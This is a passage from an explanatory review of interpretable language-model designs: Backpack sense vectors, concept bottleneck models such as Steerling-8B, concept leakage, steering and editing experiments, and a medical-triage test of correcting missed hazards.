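| "says", sense 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "Nurse", sense 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "says", sense 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The weighted sum of the rows gives logits of 2.1 for "she" and 0.5 for "he", so "she" is about five times as likely. The first sense of "Nurse" contributes 1.2 to "she" and −0.6 to "he". Halving that sense vector halves both contributions. The logits become 1.5 and 0.8, and "she" is then only about twice as likely as "he".

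If the same vector had a weight of 0.1 in another text, halving it would again halve both contributions, but the odds of "she" against "he" would fall by a factor of only 1.16, compared with about 2.5 here.

### What is guaranteed

If someone adds a vector Δ to one sense vector of a word, the logits change by

A · (E·Δ)

where A is the weight of that sense, added up over every place where the word occurs in the prefix. The edit doesn't alter A, because the transformer that computes the weights never uses the sense vectors. For a given prefix, the direction of the change is therefore fixed by the edit, and its size depends only on A.

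A isn't known until the model has processed the prefix, but it can't exceed 1. So in the example, halving the vector can divide the odds of "she" against "he" by at most e^1.5, or about 4.5, in any text. A user can calculate this limit in advance, which nobody can do for a steering vector in the middle of a transformer.

Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, tested such predictions on Backpacks they had trained. At 300 points in a text, they removed, one at a time, the ten sense vectors that contributed most to a token's logit. The predicted and observed changes differed by about one part in a million, which is rounding error. When they trained a version with a small non-linear network after the sum, the typical error rose to 48%. The original design therefore meets Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition almost exactly, and it does so for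 edits of any size, unlike the approximation a·J·v for ordinary transformers.

The guarantee covers a single step, because the transformer computes new weights once the edit changes a token. Even within that step, the guarantee applies only to the odds between two tokens, not to the probability of either. An edit that raises the logit of "he" can still make "he" less probable if it raises other logits more.

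### What a sense vector means

To interpret a sense vector, people list the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most. For the word "science", one sense vector raises the logits of "fiction" and "denial", another those of "replication" and "citation", and a third those of "experiments" and "rats". Senses with the same number often have similar roles for different words. Sense 12 mostly raises the logits of related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty", while sense 3 raises those of likely next words, such as "cutter" for "pizza". Hewitt and colleagues wrote these descriptions themselves after training.

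A sense vector needn't have one human meaning. Sense 10 of many profession words favours the stereotypical pronoun, but for "nurse" it raises "professional" slightly more than "She". For "developer" it lowers "She" and "herself", but also "corruption" and "HR". Removing sense 10 to reduce gender bias would also make "professional" less likely after "nurse", relative to words that the vector doesn't affect. A user can predict this side effect from the list of words that the vector raises and lowers before making the edit, as should be possible with interpretable parts if the opacity argument is right.

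Every sense vector has a score for each of the 50,257 tokens, but in practice people look only at the highest-scoring ones. Hewitt and colleagues, who don't consider any architecture inherently interpretable, warn that these top few show only a small part of the vector's possible uses. They describe sense vectors as encoding what is useful for prediction, which doesn't match dictionary senses.

### The cost in size and quality

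Hewitt and colleagues compared their largest Backpack with a standalone transformer the same size as the one that computes the Backpack's weights. They trained both on about 52 billion tokens of English web text. The two models predicted new text about equally well, with perplexities of 20.1 for the Backpack and 20.2 for the transformer. But the Backpack had 170 million parameters in total, compared with the transformer's 124 million, and took 1.4 times as long to run. It did better at predicting the last word of passages that require long context (37.5% against 34.9%) and worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (76.3% against 81.9%).

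Backpacks compare less favourably with transformers when both have the same number of parameters. Skianis and colleagues measured a perplexity of 24.6 for the original Backpack design and 21.1 for a transformer, each with about 70 million parameters. At 350 million parameters, with different training data, the perplexities were 20.5 and 18.0.

Little of this gap comes from the simple sum that makes the contributions readable. Putting a non-linear network after the sum improved the smaller Backpack's perplexity by about 0.6. A larger part comes from the parameters used for sense vectors, which left room for 8 transformer layers instead of 14. An 8-layer transformer had a perplexity of 23.4.

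### Steering towards a topic

To control the topic of a text, Hewitt and colleagues start with one to three words, such as "arts" and "culture". They rank all the sense vectors by how strongly each favours these words and multiply the weights of the highest-ranked ones, by up to 3.3 at the strongest setting. As the topic appears in the text, the method gradually returns the weights to normal.

They compared this with PPLM, which instead adjusts a transformer's internal states by following a gradient. For each of 17 topics, they generated 500 texts at each strength and used a classifier to judge whether the texts were on topic. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, with 1 as the best score:

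| Model and control | On topic | Share of tokens that are topic words | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, none | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| Transformer, medium PPLM | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| Transformer, strong PPLM | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| Backpack, none | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strongest | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

At similar success rates, the Backpack's texts were much closer to human writing than PPLM's and repeated the topic words less. PPLM could reach a slightly higher success rate, 40.8%, but its MAUVE score was then only 0.25.

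This is good evidence that sense vectors are useful for control, but it doesn't test whether their effects can be predicted. The method changes the weights of a large share of the vectors at once, and its effects build up over a whole text. Hewitt and colleagues measured the success rate at each strength by generating texts, much as people tune a steering vector.

### Reducing gender bias

The experiment on gender bias is closer to the original argument. Hewitt and colleagues read the vectors, noticed that sense 10 carried the stereotype, and reduced that sense for 40 profession words. To measure bias, they divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller for each prompt and averaged the ratios, so an unbiased model would score 1.

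| Model and edit | Average ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, removal tuned for each word | 2.16 | 65% |

The percentages are reductions in the ratio's excess over 1. The unedited Backpack's ratio exceeded 1 by 3.34. Removing sense 10 lowered the ratio by 1.46, or 44% of that excess, and tuning lowered it by 2.18, or 65%. As shares of the whole ratio, the reductions would be 34% and 50%.

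For the transformer, Hewitt and colleagues estimated a gender direction by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", and removed it from the profession's entry in the token table. All the later layers process the altered entry. Tuning how much to remove for each profession brought no further improvement. The comparison shows that this edit works poorly at the bottom of a transformer, but they didn't compare the Backpack with fine-tuning or with steering at a middle layer. They also have no strong explanation for why the Backpack was less biased to begin with.

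Reading the vectors was enough to identify which one to change and in which direction, but not to predict that the ratio would fall to 2.88. The best result also required tuning the amount of removal on a separate set of prompts. As a side effect, removing sense 10 made "they" slightly more likely relative to "he" and "she".

Skianis and colleagues later measured side effects more thoroughly, using 20 professions. They calculated which sense of each word most strongly favoured one pronoun over the other, so they could choose each edit before trying it. In a 170-million-parameter model with the original design, removing these senses reduced the typical odds between the pronouns from about 5.7:1 to about 3.3:1. The probabilities of tokens unrelated to gender changed by a KL divergence of 0.052 (0 means no change). Perplexity on ordinary text barely changed after any of their edits, but this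 is weak evidence of safety because most ordinary text doesn't mention the edited professions.

### Editing what a model associates with a word

Hewitt and colleagues also tried to make a Backpack associate the MacBook with HP instead of Apple. They removed the component of each "MacBook" sense vector that favoured "Apple" and added a matching one for "HP", so vectors unrelated to Apple stayed almost the same.

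One of the resulting texts began with the MacBook's form factor and continued that "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". The sentence mentions HP in the right place but doesn't clearly say that HP makes the MacBook. The paper shows only a few samples, including one where an American football player changes teams, and reports no success rate and no test of what else the model got wrong.

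In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested edits of this kind more systematically. They gave a model one simple example of each correction, such as the capital of Mauritius, and tested it on more complex texts, while strictly limiting any loss of general quality. For each example, their method automatically selects about ten sense vectors and retrains them. It raised success rates by 4.8%, compared with 0.3% for the next best method.

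They then added the resulting changes in the Backpack's logits to GPT-J's logits. GPT-J is an ordinary transformer 35 times as large. Under the strictest limit on loss of general quality, this raised success rates by 4.1%, compared with 1.0% for editing GPT-J directly. The gains are small, but they suggest that a small editable model could help correct a larger one. However, training changes the sense vectors here without anyone having to read them, so the method may succeed because the Backpack has many separate, word-specific parts to adjust, whether or not people understand them.

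### A Backpack for Chinese characters

Chinese words often consist of several characters, and a character may contribute little to the meaning of the word. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) trained a Backpack that treats each character as a token. It had 134 million parameters and a perplexity of 9.18, while a transformer with 104 million parameters had a perplexity of 8.87. Training the Backpack was less stable, which they attribute to not rescaling the weighted sum. Rescaling would have made the sense vectors' contributions non-linear.

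The word for "soldier" combines a character for "man" or "warrior" with one for "arms". Removing sense 15 from the "arms" character lowered the ratio between the pronouns after "soldier" from 58 to 21. A similar edit lowered the ratio for "police" from 24 to 9, but it lowered the ratio for "teacher" only from 4.7 to 3.7.

Removing the sense from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. Reducing sense 3 greatly lowered the bias for "police" but didn't work for other words. The effect of each edit on the logits is still exact, but a user has to find the right vector for each word. Changing a character also affects every word that contains it. Sun and Hewitt have no solution for borrowed words whose characters represent only sounds. English has a similar problem with tokens that are fragments of words.

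### Weights that can be negative

In the original Backpack, the weight on a sense vector can't be negative. When "bank" appears in a text about finance, for example, the model can ignore the sense related to rivers by giving it a weight of zero, but it can't subtract that sense. Skianis and colleagues allow negative weights by computing each weight as the difference between two non-negative ones. In one of their examples, the river sense of "bank" had a weight of −0.50 in a financial text.

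This improved perplexity from 24.6 to 23.5 at 70 million parameters and from 20.5 to 20.0 at 350 million. It also made edits more effective at the two larger sizes tested. In the 170-million-parameter model, reversing the effect of the most gendered sense reduced bias by 40%, while removing that sense in the original design reduced it by 31% with about the same side effects. But the comparison used only one model of each kind at each size, and at 70 million parameters edits worked better in the original design.

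The contributions are still exact for a known prefix, but their direction is no longer fixed. Every sense in the smallest model had positive weights in some contexts and negative weights in others. Halving a vector that favours "he" would therefore make "he" less likely relative to "she" in one text and more likely in another. This loses an important part of what Hewitt and colleagues wanted, because people can't know the direction of an edit before they see the context.

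### Larger models and existing ones

Hewitt and colleagues don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers or whether they would remain competitive at larger sizes. The largest one they trained is far smaller than the models most people use today. Later researchers have applied the design to other tasks, including document ranking in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025), but have scaled it up only modestly.

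In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) trained Backpacks based on transformers with 124, 345 and 762 million parameters, then adapted them to Indonesian and Swahili. Average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions rose by about 2 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, but even the largest scored only slightly above chance. They leave open whether the approach would work with 7 billion parameters or more, and they didn't test whether edits to sense vectors remain useful as models grow.

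Converting an existing transformer would avoid training a large Backpack from scratch. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried this with the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2. Its perplexity rose from 25 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. Even when they kept the original transformer unchanged and trained only the new parts, perplexity was 237. They think a sum of a few dozen sense vectors can't carry all the information in the hidden state it replaces.

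Their alternative, called ACROS, keeps the original hidden state B and adds the weighted sum of sense vectors, M, just before the model computes the logits:

H = B + g·M

Training sets the number g, which starts at zero. This preserved the model's perplexity, and people can still calculate exactly what each sense vector adds. But ACROS keeps the model's quality by leaving nearly all of the prediction to the part that people can't read. The sense vectors' measured contribution was only about 1.7%, and strengthening one of them by 20% changed the combined probability of suitable words by roughly 0.1%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the contribution was slightly smaller and the vectors matched human judgements of word similarity less well. Cruz and Aji suggest that a better model needs the added vectors less, so training gives them less influence.

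## Concept bottleneck language models and the tests of their control

People interpret a Backpack's sense vectors after training, by looking at which words each one makes more likely. With a concept bottleneck, developers choose a list of concepts first, then train the model to pass its predictions through them. Madsen and colleagues credit the idea to Koh and colleagues (2020), who used it for classification. Such a network might estimate from a photo whether a bird has a red crown or a hooked beak, then identify the species from those estimates alone.

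Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs described in full in August 2026, applies this to a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model that starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in one at a time. It begins with the position where its confidence is highest, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right.

### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual

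To make the list of concepts, the developers split documents into chunks, usually of about 150 tokens. A language model tagged 44 million chunks, and the developers merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A classifier then labelled the roughly 11 billion chunks of training text. In a small blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

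No list covers everything that matters for predicting text, so Steerling also has about 100,000 unknown concepts, which it learns without labels. Whatever neither kind captures goes into a residual. The hidden state after the last transformer layer is then

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

where Kᵢ is the fixed vector of a known concept and kᵢ its activation, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the text. Uⱼ and uⱼ are the same for the unknown concepts, and ε is the residual. Since the model only has to multiply h by the unembedding matrix to get the logits, each part makes a separate contribution to every logit.

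One of the known concepts is "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations", which Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, uses as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prefix is "My landlord kept the", and that only two known concepts are active:

| Part | Activation | Adds to "deposit" | Adds to "key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord relations | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Formal tone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
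| All unknown concepts | | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Residual | | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Logit | | 3.5 | 2.4 |

"Deposit" is about three times as likely as "key". If someone sets the tenant-landlord activation to zero and leaves the rest alone, the logits become 1.5 for "deposit" and 1.9 for "key", which makes "key" about one and a half times as likely. They can calculate this without running the altered model, so the edit meets the agreement condition with a tolerance of zero.

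However, the parts would add up exactly even if every concept vector were random, because the residual is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the concepts from the hidden state. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean what their labels suggest, or that the model relies on them much. The residual also has to keep its old value during an edit, because recalculating it would cancel the edit completely.

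### Training the parts to do different jobs

Several training objectives try to make the sum informative as well as exact. Besides the usual loss for predicting tokens, a concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the developers combine the activations of its masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is

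1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64

A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to fill in what the correctly labelled ones leave out, which keeps the residual small. An independence loss penalises linear overlap between the total from the known concepts and the total from the unknown ones. The developers also randomly drop the residual during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't depend too heavily on it.

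These measures partly worked. The concepts' share of the logits, ignoring plus and minus signs, averaged 85% after the main training, 88% after a further 150 billion tokens and 89% after instruction training. But this share includes the unknown concepts, so in the landlord example it would be 91% for "deposit", although the labelled concepts supply only 60%. The independence loss, where lower is better, fell from 1.9 to 1.5 during the further training but rose to 2.9 during instruction training, so the known and unknown parts ended up overlapping more than before.

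### Steering before the sum

The exact sum would be most useful if people steered by editing it. For amplifying a concept, though, Madsen and colleagues add its vector to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onward. They set the strength as

γ = τ / p

where p is the largest amount by which one unit of the concept's direction could raise any token's logit, and τ is the rise they want. If p is 0.5 and they want a rise of 4, the strength is 8.

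That calculation would be right for a single addition just before the logits. Here, later layers transform each addition before the next one is made, and the model then recomputes all its concept activations from the altered hidden state. Adding the tenant-landlord vector could therefore also change the formal tone, the unknown concepts and the residual. The sum still accounts exactly for the new logits, but its terms are known only after the altered model has run, so predicting the effect is about as hard as with any other steering vector.

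In an early test, adding a concept's vector failed to make the model activate that concept at any strength for roughly a third of the concepts tried, mostly less common ones. This can happen because Steerling uses separate weights to detect a concept and to write its vector into the sum. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem when a feature that detects a word doesn't make the model more likely to produce it.

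The developers addressed this with four short training phases, in which they added concept vectors to the hidden states, as in steering, and rewarded the model both for activating the concept and for giving more probability to words typical of it. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, this raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2 and the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24, while accuracy on five benchmarks hardly changed. The fix is sensible, but it would presumably also help with vectors that nobody could interpret.

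Suppressing a concept has a different side effect, which people can predict. A concept's vector raises some logits and lowers others, so subtracting it does the reverse. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept for academic and commercial publishing. Subtracting its vector makes publishing words less likely, as intended, but also raises the logits of words that the vector lowers, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". If the vector raises the logit for "journal" by 2 and lowers the one for "breakpoints" by 1.5, subtracting it once lowers "journal" by 2 and raises "breakpoints" by 1.5.

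The remedy is to subtract only the positive part:

new logit = old logit − s · ReLU(a)

where a is what the vector adds to that token and s is the strength. "Journal" still falls by 2s, and "breakpoints" keeps its old logit. This correction acts on the logits, so its immediate effect is exact, as with guided decoding. But the developers combine it with a push against the concept in earlier layers, and the effect of the combination can't be read from the vector.

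### The developer's steering scores

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts. They generated 128-token texts from a fixed prompt, and a judging model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no control | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
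| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. After the further training, steering roughly matched the earlier model's prompting score. Steerling had no instruction training at that stage, so prompting didn't have the advantage it has in chat models.

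The harmonic means somewhat overstate how well the steering worked because they are calculated from average scores. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, although every text would have scored 0 on one measure. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each steered text and then averaged the results, that average rose from 0.84 to 0.96 with the further training.

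In February 2026, Nguyen, who also works at Guide Labs, had reported testing the first public release on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.02 to 0.78 and lowered quality from 1.63 to 1.37. The two tests used different concepts and prompts, so they don't show how much the model improved between them. Both tests measure how strong the steering was, not how well anyone could predict it.

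### What the concept layer costs

To test whether the concept layer makes a model worse, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They tested both their diffusion design and ordinary models that write from left to right. The layer slightly changed how the loss fell with more computing power, but they found no penalty that grew with model size. Because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the model grows, the layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling.

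A formula fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. Larger models also identified concepts better, and the words their concept vectors promoted matched the concepts' labels more closely. For Steerling, a judging model rated this match 3.8 out of 5 on average. These results are encouraging for readability, but none of them measures whether steering becomes more predictable as models grow.

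Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind LLaMA3 8B (60.0%), OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) and LLaDA 8B (61.8%), another diffusion model. All five other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power for training as Steerling. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA and 55.4% for LLaMA3.

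It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to the concept layer. The other models had different training data and more computing power, and none of them is Steerling without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to masking too much text late in the main training, which reduced the model's knowledge scores, and to including too little mathematics and code. The comparison between matched small models is better evidence, and it suggests that the concept layer reduces performance modestly.

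### Concept leakage

A person who edits a concept usually assumes that its activation contains information only about that concept. Concept leakage occurs when the activation also contains other information. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender.

Suppose a fully active sports vector raises the logit of "he" by 5 relative to "she", and the other parts of the sum lower it by 4.25. The model gives the sports concept an activation of 0.9 in reports on men's matches and 0.8 in reports on women's matches. The logit of "he" is then 0.25 higher than that of "she" in the men's reports (4.5 − 4.25) and 0.25 lower in the women's (4 − 4.25). Both activations are high, so the concept looks like a good detector of sport. But raising the activation from 0.8 to 0.9 to make a report on a women's match sound sportier also makes the model favour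 "he" over "she".

The loss for predicting tokens encourages the model to store information about gender in the activation for "sports", because that information helps predict pronouns wherever it is stored. To discourage this, Steerling's developers often replaced the predicted activations with the labels during training. A label is either 0 or 1, so it can't carry extra information the way a difference between 0.8 and 0.9 can. They reduced the replacement rate from 100% to 50% over the main training, and to zero by the end of the further training, because there are no labels when people use the model. The independence loss doesn't solve the problem either, because it separates the known concepts from the unknown ones, and information about gender stored in "sports" is already on the known side.

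Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the concept loss used in training, which rewards a part for containing its concept but does not limit what else it contains. A part could store the entire input and still have a perfect concept loss.

They tested this on image classifiers by leaving some facts about the pictures out of the list of concepts, such as the colours of the floor and walls in one dataset of drawn shapes. They then measured leakage as the amount by which the concept layer reduced uncertainty about the missing facts, beyond what the concept labels already revealed, with zero meaning no leakage.

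Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck, adds a penalty for anything in a part that its label can't predict. For a concept that is either present or absent, the penalty pulls the part's value towards 3 or −3. If two pictures with the same concept have values of 3.4 and 2.6, that difference could carry other information, so training shrinks it. Training also adds random noise to the values, which makes small differences less useful. The strictest version gave these results:

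| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, minimal bottleneck | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28% | 0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (drawn shapes) | 18% | 0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

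The remedy removed all measured leakage from the two artificial datasets but little from the small photos. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider the loss of accuracy a defect, because a model limited to the listed concepts should fail when those concepts are insufficient. That fits the definition, but few people would want a classifier that is right only a quarter of the time. A milder penalty did much better on the drawn shapes, cutting leakage to 2.5% while keeping accuracy at 100%.

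They also replaced predicted concepts with the correct ones to see if the classifications improved. With ordinary bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, apparently because the corrections overwrote leaked information that the classifier had been using. Minimal bottlenecks with a mild or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections, except on the animal photos, where little had leaked and all the methods did about equally well.

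A penalty this strict would probably ruin a language model unless another part of the model could carry the other information. Steerling's unknown concepts and residual already do this, and Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding something similar to their own design. Nobody knows yet whether the penalty would work with 33,000 concepts and ordinary text.

### Testing what a concept controls

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns requirements of this kind into tests. It defines interpretability for a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and describes changes that should or shouldn't affect a model. It then measures how interpretable a model is by how far the model departs from each requirement.

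One requirement is that a concept has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, so any change that increases the concept in the user's judgement must also increase the model's score for it. The leaking sports concept would fail this requirement. If someone adds a little more sport to a report on a men's match but also changes the team to a women's one, the concept's score may drop from 0.9 to just over 0.8 despite the added sport.

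Another requirement is that the output stays the same when the concepts are held fixed. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture shouldn't change the answer. Steerling can't meet this requirement with its labelled concepts alone, because its unknown concepts and residual can change the logits while every labelled concept stays the same. The leaking sports concept would not cause a failure on this test, because the hidden information about gender is part of the activation that the tester holds fixed. A model's output can therefore depend entirely on labelled concepts even if the labels don't describe everything those concepts encode.

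Barbiero and colleagues also require that the concepts combine in a way the user can follow, because nobody can check a rule with a thousand conditions. Further training brought Steerling closer to this by limiting each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, though 160 contributions to a single token are still a lot to read.

They report that language models built to these requirements match equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. This needn't contradict the results on images. A bottleneck that discards useful information must reduce accuracy, but a model can avoid that loss if it has another route for the information. The designer then has to stop that route from undoing the user's changes to the concepts.

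### Correcting missed medical hazards

Developers hope that readable concepts will help people correct a model's mistakes. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts behind a harmful answer and suppressing them. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this kind of correction in March 2026 on medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention.

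The test used 400 cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of medicines. A doctor wrote half the cases, and the other half were anonymised messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Three doctors agreed on the correct label for each case. The models answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

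Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards, and the ordinary chat model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65. Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed ones in four ways:

- **Concept steering.** For each case, they picked the 20 Steerling concepts that differed most between detected and missed hazards in the other cases, and changed their activations in the final sum. They did the same with random concepts. These results cover the 132 hazards written by the doctor.
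- **Autoencoder features.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average values in detected cases, or to twice those values.
- **Patching.** They used the logit lens to find the layer where detected and missed hazards differed most, and added the average difference between their hidden states there.
- **A vector from the probes' best layer.** They trained linear probes to recognise hazards at every layer, and added the average difference between detected and missed hazards at the layer with the best probe.

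| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to high but normal values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering made the model miss more hazards it had previously caught than it corrected, and it was statistically no better than changing random concepts. Turning hazard-related concepts off also worked about as well as turning them up, which would not be expected if they controlled whether the model notices a hazard. The steering vector did best, but it left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a strength of 1, it corrected five missed hazards but made the model miss five it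 had previously caught.

Steering may have failed because the chosen concepts barely distinguished detected hazards from missed ones, with average activations of 0.053 and 0.051 respectively. Basu and colleagues also infer that the concepts contribute very little to the output, since 99.92% of all activations were below 0.01. That inference is weaker, because with 33,732 concepts, about 27 are still active per case, and concepts unrelated to the message should be inactive in a working concept layer.

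### How much the triage study can show

Steerling was a poor candidate for correction. Before correction, it flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. It was also a base model without instruction training, while Qwen was a chat model. Basu and colleagues tested concept steering only on Steerling and the other methods only on Qwen, so we can't tell from their study which method would work best on the same model.

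Chance may explain many of the changes. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline answers at a temperature of 1 and mention greedy decoding only for the patching and vector tests. If Steerling wrote a new set of answers that flagged 35% of hazards, unrelated to the first set, it would appear to correct 35% of the missed hazards and lose 65% of the detected ones. Setting random concepts to zero gave similar figures, 31% and 62%. The study's conditions don't include a second unsteered run, which would have shown how many answers change without steering.

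There is also some doubt about what the settings did. Basu and colleagues describe them as target activations between 0 and 1. The example on PyPI, a website that distributes Python software, sets the same option to 2.0 to amplify a concept and −1.0 to suppress it. Those values look more like steering strengths. If the version they used worked that way, a setting of zero may not have removed the concept.

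The early release dates from February 2026. Its announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), states that editing concepts changes the model's behavior because over 84% of the contribution to its tokens comes from the concept layer. The August report describes better steering, but through vectors added in earlier layers. Both documents report 1.35 trillion training tokens, so the model may not have changed much.

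The scoring program failed to credit many reasonable answers, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73% and Steerling's from 35% to 43%. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But Qwen had actually detected about half of the hazards it was scored as missing, and a "correction" could be only a change in how the answer recommended a doctor.

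The autoencoder result provides little evidence about autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained 16,384 features on only 62,662 hidden states, fewer than four states per feature, all from the same 400 texts. About 1,455 features were active at once, compared with 50 or 100 in *Qwen-Scope*. Random features changed no classifications either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

Even the vector's success calls for some caution, because Basu and colleagues tested it on the same hazards they used to compute it, and they ran out of computing time before they could try a random vector at the same strength. At half the strength, a random vector corrected 3 hazards and lost 9, so the direction probably matters. The results also leave out the harmless cases. A vector that made every answer more likely to warn of a hazard would correct missed hazards too, but it would cause more false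 alarms.

Basu and colleagues contrast this with their best probe, which ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time. They conclude that Qwen's internal activations encode hazards that its answers fail to mention. Part of the probe's success may come from how they assembled the cases, because the doctor wrote 92% of the hazardous cases but only 27% of the harmless ones. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would rank about 83% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half.

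### Computable, specific and useful effects

If the concept settings worked as Basu and colleagues describe, anyone could have calculated how each edit would change the next token's logits. Being able to calculate this didn't help them find an edit that made Steerling detect a drug interaction. A concept's vector shows which words the concept makes more likely, but whether the model recommends seeing a doctor depends on the whole answer and on what the layers before the concept layer detected in the message.

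An effect can also be specific to its concept without correcting any errors. Suppose that a medication concept had no leakage and raised only words about medicines. If it were equally active in detected and missed hazards, turning it up would produce more text about medicines in both cases, and the model could still fail to identify that two medicines are dangerous together. By contrast, the leaking sports concept's effect on every logit can be computed exactly, but it isn't confined to sport.

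The vector from Qwen corrected more missed hazards than it caused, although its entries had no readable meaning and its effect passed through several more layers. Nobody showed that it was specific to hazards. A generally more cautious model might still be useful to a clinic that checks every urgent recommendation, if someone first measured the false alarms.
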